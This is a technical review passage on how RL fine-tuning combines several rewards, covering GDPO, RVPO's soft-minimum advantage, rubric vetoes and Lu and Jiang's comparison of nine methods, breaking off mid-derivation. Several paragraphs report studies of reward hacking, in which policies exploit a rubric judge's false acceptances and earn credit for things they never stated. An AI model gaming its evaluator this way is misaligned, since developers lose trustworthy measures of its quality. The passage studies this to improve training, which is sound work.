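Fast RL and RMOD both adjust the weights of a fixed list of rewards. Rubrics make this harder, because each prompt has its own list of criteria. One medical question might require the answer to mention a drug interaction and say when to seek urgent care, while the next might require neither. Reward-Variance Policy Optimization (RVPO), developed at Apple by Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), applies a soft minimum to each response's criteria separately, so no weights have to carry over from one prompt to the next. It changes only the step of GRPO that turns several scores into one advantage.

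### Raw sums and standardised scores

When a response has several rewards, developers usually add them up and give GRPO the total. The reward that varies most within the group then has the most influence. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to call external tools, using a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Suppose four responses have correctness rewards of 2.5, 1, −1 and −2.5 and format rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0. The totals are 2.5, 2, 0 and −2.5, so GRPO ranks a response in the wrong format first.

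Liu and colleagues' method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward before combining them:

$$Z_j=\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},\qquad A_{\text{GDPO}}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M Z_j .$$

Here $R_j$ is the response's reward on criterion $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward within the group. Liu and colleagues use the sum instead of the mean, then normalise the advantages across the whole batch, which removes the difference if every prompt has the same number of rewards. In the example, the averages are 0.16, 0.76, 0.24 and −1.16, so the second response now ranks highest. The third, a poor tool call in the right format, also ranks above the first, because standardising puts both rewards on the same scale whether or not the developer considers them equally important.

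Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model produced the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Its average tool-calling accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The model never learned the format with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A second test used rewards for answering mathematics problems correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 29.4% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It had solved 29.8% before training, so the benefit of GDPO was shorter answers without a noticeable loss of accuracy.

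Liu and colleagues also object that GRPO discards the size of a reward gap when it divides by the standard deviation. If one of two responses passes no criteria, GDPO gives the other twice as much advantage for passing two criteria as for passing one. However, they wrongly claim that GDPO would give non-zero advantages when three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on another. The totals are all equal, so the policy learns nothing from GRPO. It learns nothing from GDPO either, because the standardised scores on the two rewards are exact opposites and cancel.

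GDPO still lets a high score make up for a low one. A response with standardised scores of 2 and −1 gets the same advantage as one with 0.5 on both. As a result, the policy improves on easy criteria and ignores difficult ones, a failure that Montero and colleagues call "constraint neglect".

### The RVPO advantage

RVPO replaces GDPO's mean with the soft minimum:

$$A_{\text{RVPO}}=-\frac1k\log\Big(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M e^{-kZ_j}\Big).$$

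As $k$ approaches zero this becomes the GDPO advantage, and as $k$ grows it approaches the lowest standardised score. To see what happens in between, write each score as the response's mean score plus a deviation, $Z_j=\mu_Z+\delta_j$. The deviations average zero, so for small $k\delta_j$ the average of $e^{-k\delta_j}$ is about $1+\frac{k^2}{2}\sigma_Z^2$, where $\sigma_Z^2$ is the variance across the criteria of this one response. Since $\log(1+u)\approx u$ for small $u$,

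$$A_{\text{RVPO}}\approx\mu_Z-\frac k2\,\sigma_Z^2 .$$

As with any soft minimum of this form, the weight on criterion $j$ is proportional to $e^{-kZ_j}$. Suppose a response has standardised scores of 1.5, 1.0 and −1.0:

| $k$ | Advantage | Mean minus $k/2$ times the variance | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GDPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17, 0.22, 0.60 |
| 2 | −0.46 | −0.67 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 |
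| ∞ (hard minimum) | −1.00 | no limit | 0, 0, 1 |

A response that scores 0.4 on all three criteria has an advantage of 0.4 at every $k$. GDPO ranks it below the uneven response, while RVPO ranks it higher even at $k=0.5$. At $k=2$, the weakest criterion has nearly all the weight, so the minimum is soft only early in the medical training runs, in which $k$ rises from 0.5 to 2.

Montero and colleagues also tested the variance formula directly, with $\beta=1$ in place of the coefficient $k/2$. The advantage can then fall when one score improves, as it can with the variance penalty for reward-model ensembles. In the example, raising the first score from 1.5 to 2.0 reduces the advantage from −0.67 to −0.89.

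### The minimum is relative to the group

A standardised score shows how a response compares with others to the same prompt, so the lowest score need not belong to the hardest criterion. Suppose that 15 of 16 responses pass an easy criterion and only one passes a hard one. Passing the hard criterion gives a score of 3.87 and failing it only −0.26, because almost every response fails it. For the easy criterion the scores are 0.26 and −3.87. If the response that passes the hard criterion also passes the easy one, the advantages before batch normalisation are:

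| Response | GDPO | RVPO, $k=2$ | Mean minus variance | Hard minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only the easy criterion (14 responses) | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| Passes both | 2.07 | 0.60 | −1.20 | 0.26 |
| Fails both | −2.07 | −3.53 | −5.33 | −3.87 |

RVPO gives the one complete response much less credit than GDPO does and penalises the unusual failure more. The mean-minus-variance version ranks the complete response below the 14 responses that fail the hard criterion.

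Montero and colleagues describe RVPO as weighting criteria by difficulty. In a sense it does, since the hard criterion gets about 65% of the weight on average over the 16 responses. But that weight falls mostly on responses that score −0.26 on the criterion, as nearly all of them do, and it disappears for the one that succeeds. The formula therefore seems better suited to preventing lapses on criteria the model usually meets than to teaching it new ones. If all 16 responses fail a safety criterion, they all score zero on it, so the failure doesn't lower any response's score relative to the others.

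### The medical rubric test

The training data were 20,000 clinical prompts with 5 to 17 criteria each. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each criterion was met. Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters for 300 steps, with 16 responses per prompt. Every 50 steps, they tested a checkpoint on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with their own grading rubrics. Besides GDPO and the hard minimum, they tested GRPO with a holistic score, a single number the judge gives the whole response.

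The revised version of the paper averages over five seeds. The results for the largest model were:

| Method, 14B | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Share of peak lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 | 15% |
| Hard minimum | 0.243 | 0.157 | 35% |
| GRPO, holistic score | 0.242 | 0.143 | 41% |
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 | 80% |

RVPO's lead over the hard minimum and the holistic score is small at the best checkpoint and much larger at the end of training, so its main benefit here is that it keeps its performance as training continues. A developer who tests checkpoints regularly and stops at the right time would lose little by using a holistic score, which also needs only one judgment per response instead of up to 17.

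At 7B, the holistic score ended slightly ahead of RVPO (0.160 against 0.152), while the hard minimum fell to 0.041. In an earlier version of the paper, which had one run per method, RVPO ended ahead at this size (0.204 against 0.193). Montero and colleagues argued then that the collapses were unlikely to be due to chance because similar patterns appeared at three model sizes. The additional seeds support that argument for GDPO at 14B but reverse the order of RVPO and the holistic score at 7B.

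The hard minimum did better than GDPO at 14B but failed at 7B. Montero and colleagues attribute its instability to a training signal that comes from one criterion at a time, which makes optimisation oscillate as the worst criterion changes. Varying rubric lengths may also contribute. For independent standard normal scores, the expected minimum is −1.16 with 5 criteria and −1.79 with 17, so prompts with long rubrics get lower advantages on average, regardless of how good the responses are. Normalising across the batch removes the overall average, but the remaining differences between prompts add noise to the updates.

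HealthBench also gives scores on five separate axes. The table compares the best checkpoints of the single 7B runs from the earlier version, in percent:

| Axis | GDPO | RVPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication quality | 47.0 | 45.1 | −1.9 |
| Instruction following | 32.5 | 30.1 | −2.4 |
| Accuracy | 30.0 | 33.3 | +3.3 |
| Context awareness | 18.3 | 21.2 | +2.9 |
| Completeness | 11.1 | 15.2 | +4.1 |

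Scores rose on the three lowest-scoring axes and fell on the two highest, as expected from a worst-case objective, and the average of the five rose by 1.2 points. At 14B, the single RVPO run scored higher than GDPO on all five axes. However, the axes are not the criteria used in training, so these figures do not show directly that the worst training criterion improved.

A similar test on science prompts, with 198 questions from GPQA-Diamond, was inconclusive because every method was within the margin of error.

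### Other explanations for the gain

The prompts come from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which labels criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfall. An essential criterion covers a critical fact or safety check, and a response that misses it is invalid. Montero and colleagues multiplied each score by its category's weight before standardising. Standardising cancels any positive multiplier, so in both RVPO and GDPO an essential criterion counted no more than a point of style.

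Applying the weights after standardising avoids this. In one run of each method, GDPO with weights applied this way ended at 0.213 on HealthBench and RVPO at 0.204. Results varied so much between seeds that this is weak evidence, but it suggests that applying the weights this way might have prevented much of GDPO's collapse. An average weighted like this is the most important baseline for RVPO to beat over several seeds.

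The judge may also have caused some of the decline. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical rubrics with an ordinary weighted sum. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint, where it reached 0.316. Their prompts and starting model differed from those in the RVPO experiments, so the scores are not directly comparable. But their results show that a better judge can prevent a late decline without any change to how the criteria are combined.

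### Choosing k, and the test on tool calling

Montero and colleagues chose $k$ from single 7B runs scored on HealthBench itself, with no separate validation set. A constant $k=5$ had the highest peak score, 0.241, but ended at 0.095. Raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2 during training gave a slightly lower peak and a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 ended in collapse. Their explanation is that the policy first has to acquire general abilities under an objective close to the average.

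The sharp difference between two similar schedules could also be chance. The chosen schedule's final score at 7B dropped from 0.204 in the single run to 0.152 over five seeds, as often happens when developers select a setting based on one good run. The 3B and 14B models used the same schedule without further tuning, so the 14B result is better evidence for RVPO, although it still relies on the same benchmark.

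In tool calling there were only two rewards, both computed by fixed rules, and four responses per prompt. A constant $k=1$ was enough. RVPO learned the required format faster than GRPO or GDPO, and its format results varied less between runs. Final accuracy was about the same. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RVPO and GDPO both reached 71.9% and GRPO reached 70.4%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, RVPO reached 80.4%, GDPO 80.7% and GRPO 80.3%, and runs of the same method typically differed by about 0.4 points. When the rules are reliable and the model can learn to satisfy both, the choice of objective mainly affects how quickly it does so.

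### Random labels and unreliable judges

Like Fast RL, the soft minimum gives more weight to a low score even when the score is the judge's error. To measure this, Montero and colleagues corrupted the labels for one criterion in training runs with the 3B model. With random labels, the criterion received 1.19 times an equal share of the weight under RVPO and 2.10 times under the hard minimum. In a rubric of ten criteria, that would be about 12% and 21% of the weight instead of 10%.

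A likely reason is that random labels nearly always differ within a group. A real criterion that every response passes gives them all a score of zero, whereas a random one gives about half of them a score near −1. The hard minimum therefore often comes from the random criterion.

When Montero and colleagues multiplied the corrupted criterion's standardised score by 0.2, its share of the weight fell to 0.83 times an equal share under RVPO and 0.30 times under the hard minimum. Its influence fell further, because the score itself was also five times smaller. Scaling down a score in this way only helps a developer who already knows which criterion is unreliable.

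The corruption caused no detectable loss on HealthBench, but Montero and colleagues say this does not prove that it had no effect. Some noise may be harmless. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with an earlier prediction that noisy rewards mainly slow learning as long as they remain informative. It also warns that the errors of model-based judges are neither uniform nor independent, whereas the RVPO test corrupted each response independently, with either random or overly harsh judgments.

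Rubric judges more often make the opposite mistake, false acceptance. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judgments of GPT-4o-mini, the judge used for RVPO, with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical criteria, 10.3% of its judgments were false acceptances and 6.8% were false rejections; on science criteria, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on judge errors, likewise concludes that rubric judges' errors are mostly false acceptances.

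When the judge wrongly accepts a criterion, the soft minimum no longer reflects the failure, and the policy can gain more from the error than it would under GDPO. If the judge wrongly accepts the third criterion of the response with scores of 1.5, 1.0 and −1.0, raising that score to 1.0, the advantage rises by 0.67 under GDPO, by 1.58 under RVPO at $k=2$ and by 2.00 under the hard minimum, before batch normalisation. RVPO limits exploitation of criteria the policy already meets, because raising those scores gains it little, but it increases the incentive to produce an answer that only appears to meet its worst criterion.

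Policies do find such errors. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge that all three stronger models rejected. On medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. In 36% of the errors, the judge accepted a criterion with several requirements when the response met only some of them, and in 35% it gave credit for something the response never stated. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a similar error vacuous credit and tests for it by removing the required evidence from a response and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

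*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that repeated votes from the same judge reduce random variation but cannot correct the judge's consistent errors. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses several different judges during training and includes their disagreement in the reward. That should work better when the judges make different mistakes, as with ensembles of reward models. A developer could combine this with RVPO by reducing the weight of criteria on which the judges disagree, after standardising.

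### Rules that veto a response

A veto sets some or all of the reward to zero if the response fails a criterion. The strictest version rewards only responses that pass every criterion. For pass-or-fail criteria, this is the hard minimum of the raw scores. RVPO standardises the scores first, which makes its minimum relative to the group.

*AdvancedIF* (2025) tests this rule directly. It trains Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions with an all-or-nothing reward, with the fraction of criteria passed, and with the average of the two. The results are the percentages of responses that met every criterion:

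| Reward | Complex instructions | Carried context | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fraction passed | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Average of the two | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

(The paper prints 55.7 as the average in the last row, but that is the figure for complex instructions.) The all-or-nothing reward did best overall, though it rewards exactly what the test measures. On carried context, which requires remembering instructions from earlier in a conversation, the fraction reward scored 8 points higher. The mixed reward's low average is surprising for a compromise between the other two, so these results may depend heavily on the particular training runs.

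An all-or-nothing reward gives little training signal when the rubric is hard. If a model passes each of 12 criteria 70% of the time, independently, only 1.4% of its responses pass all of them, and a group of 16 responses has a 20% chance of containing one that does. In the other groups every reward is zero, so GRPO gets no training signal from them.

Judging errors also accumulate across criteria. If a judge had an independent 6.8% chance of wrongly rejecting each satisfied criterion, a response that met all 12 would pass only 43% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's rate on medical criteria must be higher, because its 6.8% is wrongful rejections as a share of all judgments, including those on unsatisfied criteria. *AdvancedIF* reduces the problem by fine-tuning its judge on human verdicts, which raised the judge's F1 score, a measure of agreement with human labels, from 0.515 to 0.728.

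Other methods reserve the veto for selected criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to essential criteria in tasks that involve images. *RUBAS* (2026) trains agents to use tools safely, *V-Rubrics* (2026) aims to keep answers faithful to an image, and *CARE* (2026) adds criteria against reward hacking during training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria into broader dimensions and asks the judge for one verdict on each. Liu and colleagues use a similar rule for the length reward in GDPO.

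| Method | What triggers the veto | What the response loses |
|---|---|---|
| *CARE* | Any failed criterion against reward hacking | The whole reward |
| Yu and colleagues | One failed essential criterion, or two only partly met | The whole reward |
| *V-Rubrics* | A confirmed pitfall | Credit for the answer and the positive criteria |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Any failed criterion in a dimension, or a named serious fault | Credit for that dimension |
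| *RUBAS* | A failed strict criterion | That dimension gets a penalty score |
| Liu and colleagues | A wrong answer | The reward for keeping to the length limit |

In the last two methods that work by dimension, a response can still make up for failing one criterion by doing well on others. This keeps the reward informative after such a failure, but a response with a serious failure may still score well.

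There is little evidence on how much the selective vetoes contribute by themselves. Yu and colleagues' method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks, but it also changed how the judge works and how the scores are scaled, and they do not measure the veto's effect separately.

The scaling also makes the veto depend partly on how the other responses score. If all responses score well on an essential criterion, the scaling maps the lowest score to 0.5, which counts as partly met. A response that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria can therefore lose its whole reward if the other responses score slightly higher on both.

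In a cleaner comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with GDPO, first with separate rewards for correctness and length, then with the length reward available only for correct answers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 had barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, because keeping answers short was much easier than solving the problems.

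Vetoes and RVPO have different effects on a criterion that the model rarely meets. Suppose only one of 16 responses meets an essential criterion. A veto sets the other 15 rewards to zero, so GRPO gives the successful response an advantage of 3.87, provided it earns any credit. RVPO gives it much less, as in the earlier example. If all 16 fail, the veto removes the training signal from the whole prompt, while RVPO still rewards improvements on the other criteria.

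A veto is therefore the more direct way to enforce a few requirements that outweigh everything else, as long as the model sometimes meets them and the judge can check them reliably. RVPO is better suited to long rubrics of roughly equal criteria, where one wrong judgment should not remove the whole reward.

Neither can penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Even with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that models comparing answers without a rubric preferred those from before training. *Checking the Checkers* puts the figure at 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tries to cover such faults by adding a sentence to each dimension that names a condition for failure, such as advice that delays urgent care, but the developer still has to anticipate the fault.

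## Nine ways of combining rewards compared

Most tests of a worst-case objective compare it with only one or two alternatives, as Montero and colleagues did with RVPO and GDPO. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained the same language models with nine methods of combining rewards, several of which protect the weakest objective in some way.

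The main test used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with 300 for training and 100 for testing. Every response got three rewards, each 0 or 1. The accuracy reward required the right final answer. The clarity reward required a marked final answer and visible steps. The brevity reward required a response shorter than the running average of all the responses sampled so far in training, so the policy had to keep shortening its answers to keep earning it.

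Lu and Jiang first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone and on the equally weighted sum, with three seeds each. The averages in the table are calculated from their figures.

| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Average | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 0.675 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 0.363 | 1,020 |
| Brevity | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 2 |
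| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 0.773 | 113 |

Training on the average of the rewards gave a higher average (0.773) than training on accuracy alone (0.675). But its lowest reward was 0.359, so of these four policies, the one trained on accuracy alone is the best by the max-min criterion. With equal weights, accuracy rose early in training and then fell by 0.141 from its peak while the answers got shorter. Lu and Jiang call this pattern cross-objective interference. They say a run shows it if one reward falls from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range, while another improves.

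### Tchebycheff scalarisation

One of the nine methods, Tchebycheff scalarisation, comes from the wider literature on optimising several objectives. It needs an ideal point $z$, which lists a target for each component that no policy can reach on all components at once, and a set of preference weights $w_k$. It then minimises the largest weighted gap:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_k\;w_k\big(z_k-v_k(\pi)\big).$$

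If all the preference weights are equal and every component has the same ideal value, the largest gap belongs to the lowest reward, and this is the max-min objective. The smooth form replaces the maximum with

$$\frac1\kappa\log\sum_{k}\exp\big(\kappa\,w_k(z_k-v_k(\pi))\big),$$

which, like the soft minimum, moves from a weighted sum to the worst case as the sharpness $\kappa$ grows.

Tchebycheff scalarisation can select compromises that a weighted sum never ranks first. Suppose a robot has three possible policies, with rewards for speed and battery life of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.3). With weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on battery life, the third policy scores $0.3+0.3w$. The other two score $w$ and $1-w$, and the larger of these exceeds $0.3+0.3w$ for every $w$. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and weights of 2/3 on speed and 1/3 on battery life, the policies' largest weighted gaps from the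 ideal are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.27. Tchebycheff scalarisation therefore picks the third policy, which has the smallest.

This advantage exists only if the robot must commit to one policy. If it could use the first policy 65% of the time and the second 35%, its expected rewards would be (0.65, 0.35), which is better on both rewards. Returns are linear in the occupancy, as in Park and colleagues' linear programme, so the expected rewards of all randomised policies form a convex set. Every efficient compromise is therefore optimal for some weighted sum. A weighted sum misses efficient compromises only when randomisation is ruled out or the network cannot represent the mixture.

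Like any hard minimum, Tchebycheff scalarisation is also difficult to train with, because its gradient jumps when a different objective becomes the worst. In *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) measured the effect on a ground robot that searches for objects while limiting its exposure and covering the site. They trained every method with PPO on eight sets of preference weights and five seeds, and compared hypervolume, the volume of reward space containing the points that some trained policy matches or beats on every objective. Higher values mean better compromises between the objectives. The plain Tchebycheff rule scored 0.122, while the smooth form scored 0.125 at $\kappa=100$, 0.187 at $\kappa=1$ and 0.200 at $\kappa=0.1$. A weighted sum scored 0.199. The policies therefore got worse on this measure as the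 focus on the worst objective became sharper.

Their own method, PASTA, reached a hypervolume of 0.291. It lowers the sharpness when the objectives' gradients point in opposing directions and guarantees each objective a minimum share of the weight, as does the mixture of average and minimum that Ramesh and colleagues proposed. It also removes the part of each gradient that opposes another. Removing these conflicts seems to account for most of the gain. The hypervolume was 0.187 without this step and between 0.262 and 0.290 with it, at every fixed sharpness from 0.1 to 100. As printed, the policy update adds the objectives' gradients without Tchebycheff weights, which affect only the training of the value estimates. PASTA's success is therefore weak evidence for the Tchebycheff objective.

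### How the nine methods treat the weakest objective

Four of the nine methods combine the gradients of the separate objectives. The other five combine the rewards or the advantages, which is cheaper.

| Method | How it combines the objectives |
|---|---|
| Linear | Fixed, equal weights |
| Dynamic | Weights that change during training, based on each objective's gradient |
| Lagrangian | One main objective, plus weights that grow while the others are below a set floor |
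| Smooth Tchebycheff | More weight for objectives further from the ideal point |
| PAMA | The lowest advantage, with negative advantages set to zero |
| MGDA (gradients) | The combination of gradients with the smallest norm |
| Nash-MTL (gradients) | The direction with the largest product of improvements |
| FAMO (gradients) | More weight for objectives whose loss falls slowly in relative terms |
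| GradNorm (gradients) | Gradients of balanced size, with more for objectives that learn slowly |

The Tchebycheff version that Lu and Jiang used is the closest to max-min training. At each step, it increases each objective's log-weight by 0.1 times the gap between the objective's reward and its ideal value, which is the highest reward seen so far. For the three mathematics rewards, the ideal value is 1 once some response has earned each of them. Because it is then the same for all three, it cancels when the weights are rescaled, and the rule is the ordinary multiplicative-weights update with a step size of 0.1. Despite the method's name, nothing in the printed algorithm pulls the weights back towards equality. If one reward stayed 0.5 below another for 100 steps, its weight relative to the other's would grow about 150-fold.

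The Lagrangian method protects the rewards that the developer chooses to constrain. For mathematics, accuracy was the main objective, and clarity and brevity each had a floor of 0.9. This resembles the linear programme for the max-min problem, except that the developer fixes the floors in advance rather than maximising them.

MGDA protects the objective that improves least in the current update, regardless of its level. Write $g_k$ for the gradient of objective $k$. MGDA finds the weights $\lambda$ in the simplex that minimise the length of $\sum_k\lambda_kg_k$. The resulting direction also solves

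$$\max_d\;\min_k\;\langle g_k,d\rangle-\tfrac12\|d\|^2,$$

so it is a max-min problem over improvements. For gradients of (2, 0) and (0, 1), equal weights give the direction (1, 0.5), which improves the first objective by 2 and the second by 0.5 per unit step. MGDA chooses weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and the direction (0.4, 0.8), which improves both by 0.8. The smaller gradient gets the larger weight. That helps an objective that learns slowly, but an objective that is already nearly satisfied also has a small gradient.

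MGDA computes and compares a full gradient for each objective, which takes a lot of compute in a model with billions of parameters. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA to avoid this. PAMA uses an upper bound on MGDA's problem that contains only the advantages, which are single numbers. The solution is the lowest advantage if all are positive, and zero if their signs differ. PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero, so the policy learns only from responses that do better than expected on every objective.

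The derivation implies that this rule is applied to each response separately, which can discard useful information. Suppose the policy gives three responses equally often, with rewards of (1, 0.4), (0.4, 1) and (0, 0). The mean is 0.47 on both objectives, so none of the three is above average on both, and PAMA makes no update, even though avoiding the third response would improve both objectives. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a point where no small change improves every objective, but their derivation leaves out the average over responses, which is where the problem in this example arises.

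### The results for the worst objective

On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, every method except PAMA ended at least 0.10 below its peak accuracy. The Tchebycheff and Lagrangian methods ended with the highest accuracy, about 0.44, and their responses were several times longer than under most of the others. A worst-case objective should favor accuracy here, because it was the lowest of the three rewards. On the instruction-tuned version of the model, clarity fell from its peak by 0.08 under Tchebycheff and 0.10 under the Lagrangian method. These are single runs. Training on accuracy alone gave a higher accuracy, 0.535, although the single-reward runs were shorter.

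MGDA did worst, losing 0.42 from its peak accuracy. PAMA never learned the task. The model began with an accuracy of 2% and a clarity of 3%, so at most 2% of its responses could be above average on all three rewards. He and Maghsudi had reported much better results for PAMA, which beat a fixed weighted sum on both sentiment and length in eight trials with GPT-2 writing film reviews. Those rewards are continuous and presumably easier to raise together than three rewards of 0 or 1 that the model rarely earns.

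The methods did quite differently on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The rewards were the fraction of instructions followed, a word count up to 150 as a stand-in for helpfulness, and brevity as before. The model was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the results are means over three seeds. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

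| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Brevity | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 | 0.771 | 0.693 |
| Dynamic | 0.718 | 0.707 | 0.899 | 0.775 | 0.707 |
| Lagrangian | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 | 0.691 | 0.582 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 | 0.414 | 0.000 |
| PAMA | 0.969 | 0.258 | 0.068 | 0.432 | 0.068 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 | 0.833 | 0.541 |
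| GradNorm | 0.921 | 0.675 | 0.772 | 0.789 | 0.675 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 | 0.674 | 0.961 | 0.754 | 0.628 |
| FAMO | 0.998 | 0.485 | 0.987 | 0.823 | 0.485 |

Equal fixed weights gave a higher minimum reward than every other method except Dynamic, whose lead is within the noise. The method closest to max-min training had the lowest minimum because its policy collapsed to one-token responses. The policy trained with the Lagrangian method followed the most instructions but fell below the method's brevity floor of 0.85.

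Lu and Jiang do not explain the Tchebycheff collapse. Once the policy had collapsed to one-token responses, a larger weight on helpfulness could not undo it, because those responses all get the same helpfulness score.

The brevity scores are hard to compare between methods because each method's responses are scored against the average length of its own earlier ones. MGDA's responses reached the full 150 words and still scored 0.959 for brevity, presumably because its earlier responses were even longer. The average column has the same problem, so MGDA's lead there does not mean that its answers are better.

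### The covariance law

To explain why a reward can fall while the total rises, Lu and Jiang look at a single small training step. Let $p$ be the current policy's probabilities for one prompt and $s(y)$ the combined score of response $y$. The step maximises the expected score minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy. Its solution has the same form as that of KL-penalised RLHF, with the current policy as the reference:

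$$p^+(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{\mathbb E_p[e^{\eta s}]}\approx p(y)\big[1+\eta\,(s(y)-\bar s)\big],$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean score. The approximation uses $e^{\eta s}\approx1+\eta s$ for small $\eta$. Multiplying by the reward $r_k(y)$ and summing over responses gives

$$\mathbb E_{p^+}[r_k]-\mathbb E_p[r_k]=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(r_k,s)+O(\eta^2).$$

A small step therefore improves an objective if responses with a high combined score tend to do well on that objective too, and it harms the objective if they tend to do badly. With weights $\lambda_j$, the covariance is

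$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,s)=\lambda_k\mathrm{Var}(r_k)+\sum_{j\ne k}\lambda_j\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_j).$$

The reward's own term is never negative, so it can fall only if it conflicts with other rewards strongly enough to outweigh that term.

Suppose the policy gives a full solution 80% of the time and a short guess 20% of the time. The full solution earns 1 for accuracy and 0 for clarity and brevity. The short guess earns the opposite. With equal weights, their combined scores are 1/3 and 2/3, and the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is

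$$0.8\times0.2\times(1-0)\times\big(\tfrac13-\tfrac23\big)=-0.053.$$

For $\eta=0.3$, the law predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.016. The exact step multiplies the odds of the short guess by $e^{0.1}$, which raises its probability from 20% to 21.6%, so accuracy falls from 0.800 to 0.784. After 14 steps, accuracy is just below 0.50. After 40, it is 0.07, while the mean combined score has risen from 0.40 to 0.64. Accuracy would rise if its weight were above one half.

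A max-min objective would also reduce accuracy at first, because clarity and brevity start at 0.2. But its optimal policy gives each of the two responses half the time, so accuracy would stop falling at 0.5.

The experiments only partly support the law. On IFEval with equal weights, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined score on 42% of the training prompts, a far larger share than for the other two objectives, and it ended 0.04 below its starting value. But its mean covariance was slightly positive (0.0003), so the law, taken literally, predicted a small rise. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424, also despite a positive mean covariance.

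Lu and Jiang attribute these mismatches to the law describing only one step. That can't be the whole explanation, because if every step raised accuracy, accuracy would also rise over the whole run. The law also assumes an exact, separate update for each prompt, while a network shares its parameters across prompts. The covariances are measured on the training prompts, but accuracy is measured on the test prompts. With batches of 32, the 315 training steps behind the MATH-500 figures pass over the 300 training problems about 34 times, so the model could keep improving on those problems while getting worse on new ones.

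### Why Qwen3 behaved differently

Lu and Jiang tested their own method and nine others on each model. Under their definition, accuracy suffered interference in 18 of the 20 runs on the two Qwen2.5-1.5B models, but in only one of the ten runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the run with fixed equal weights. On that model, PAMA again failed to learn, but the other methods improved all three rewards together. The pattern was the same with GRPO, where 20 of the 21 runs with interference used the Qwen2.5 models.

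Conflicting gradients don't seem to explain the difference. The gradients of the three objectives mostly had non-negative cosine similarity on all three models, which moved towards zero during training.

Lu and Jiang look for the answer in the shape of the optimisation problem. If $V$ is the expected combined score and $V^*$ its maximum, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla V\|^2\ge\mu\,(V^*-V)$$

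for some $\mu>0$. Training then cannot stall far from the optimum, because the gradient is small only where the score is close to its maximum. They derive the formula

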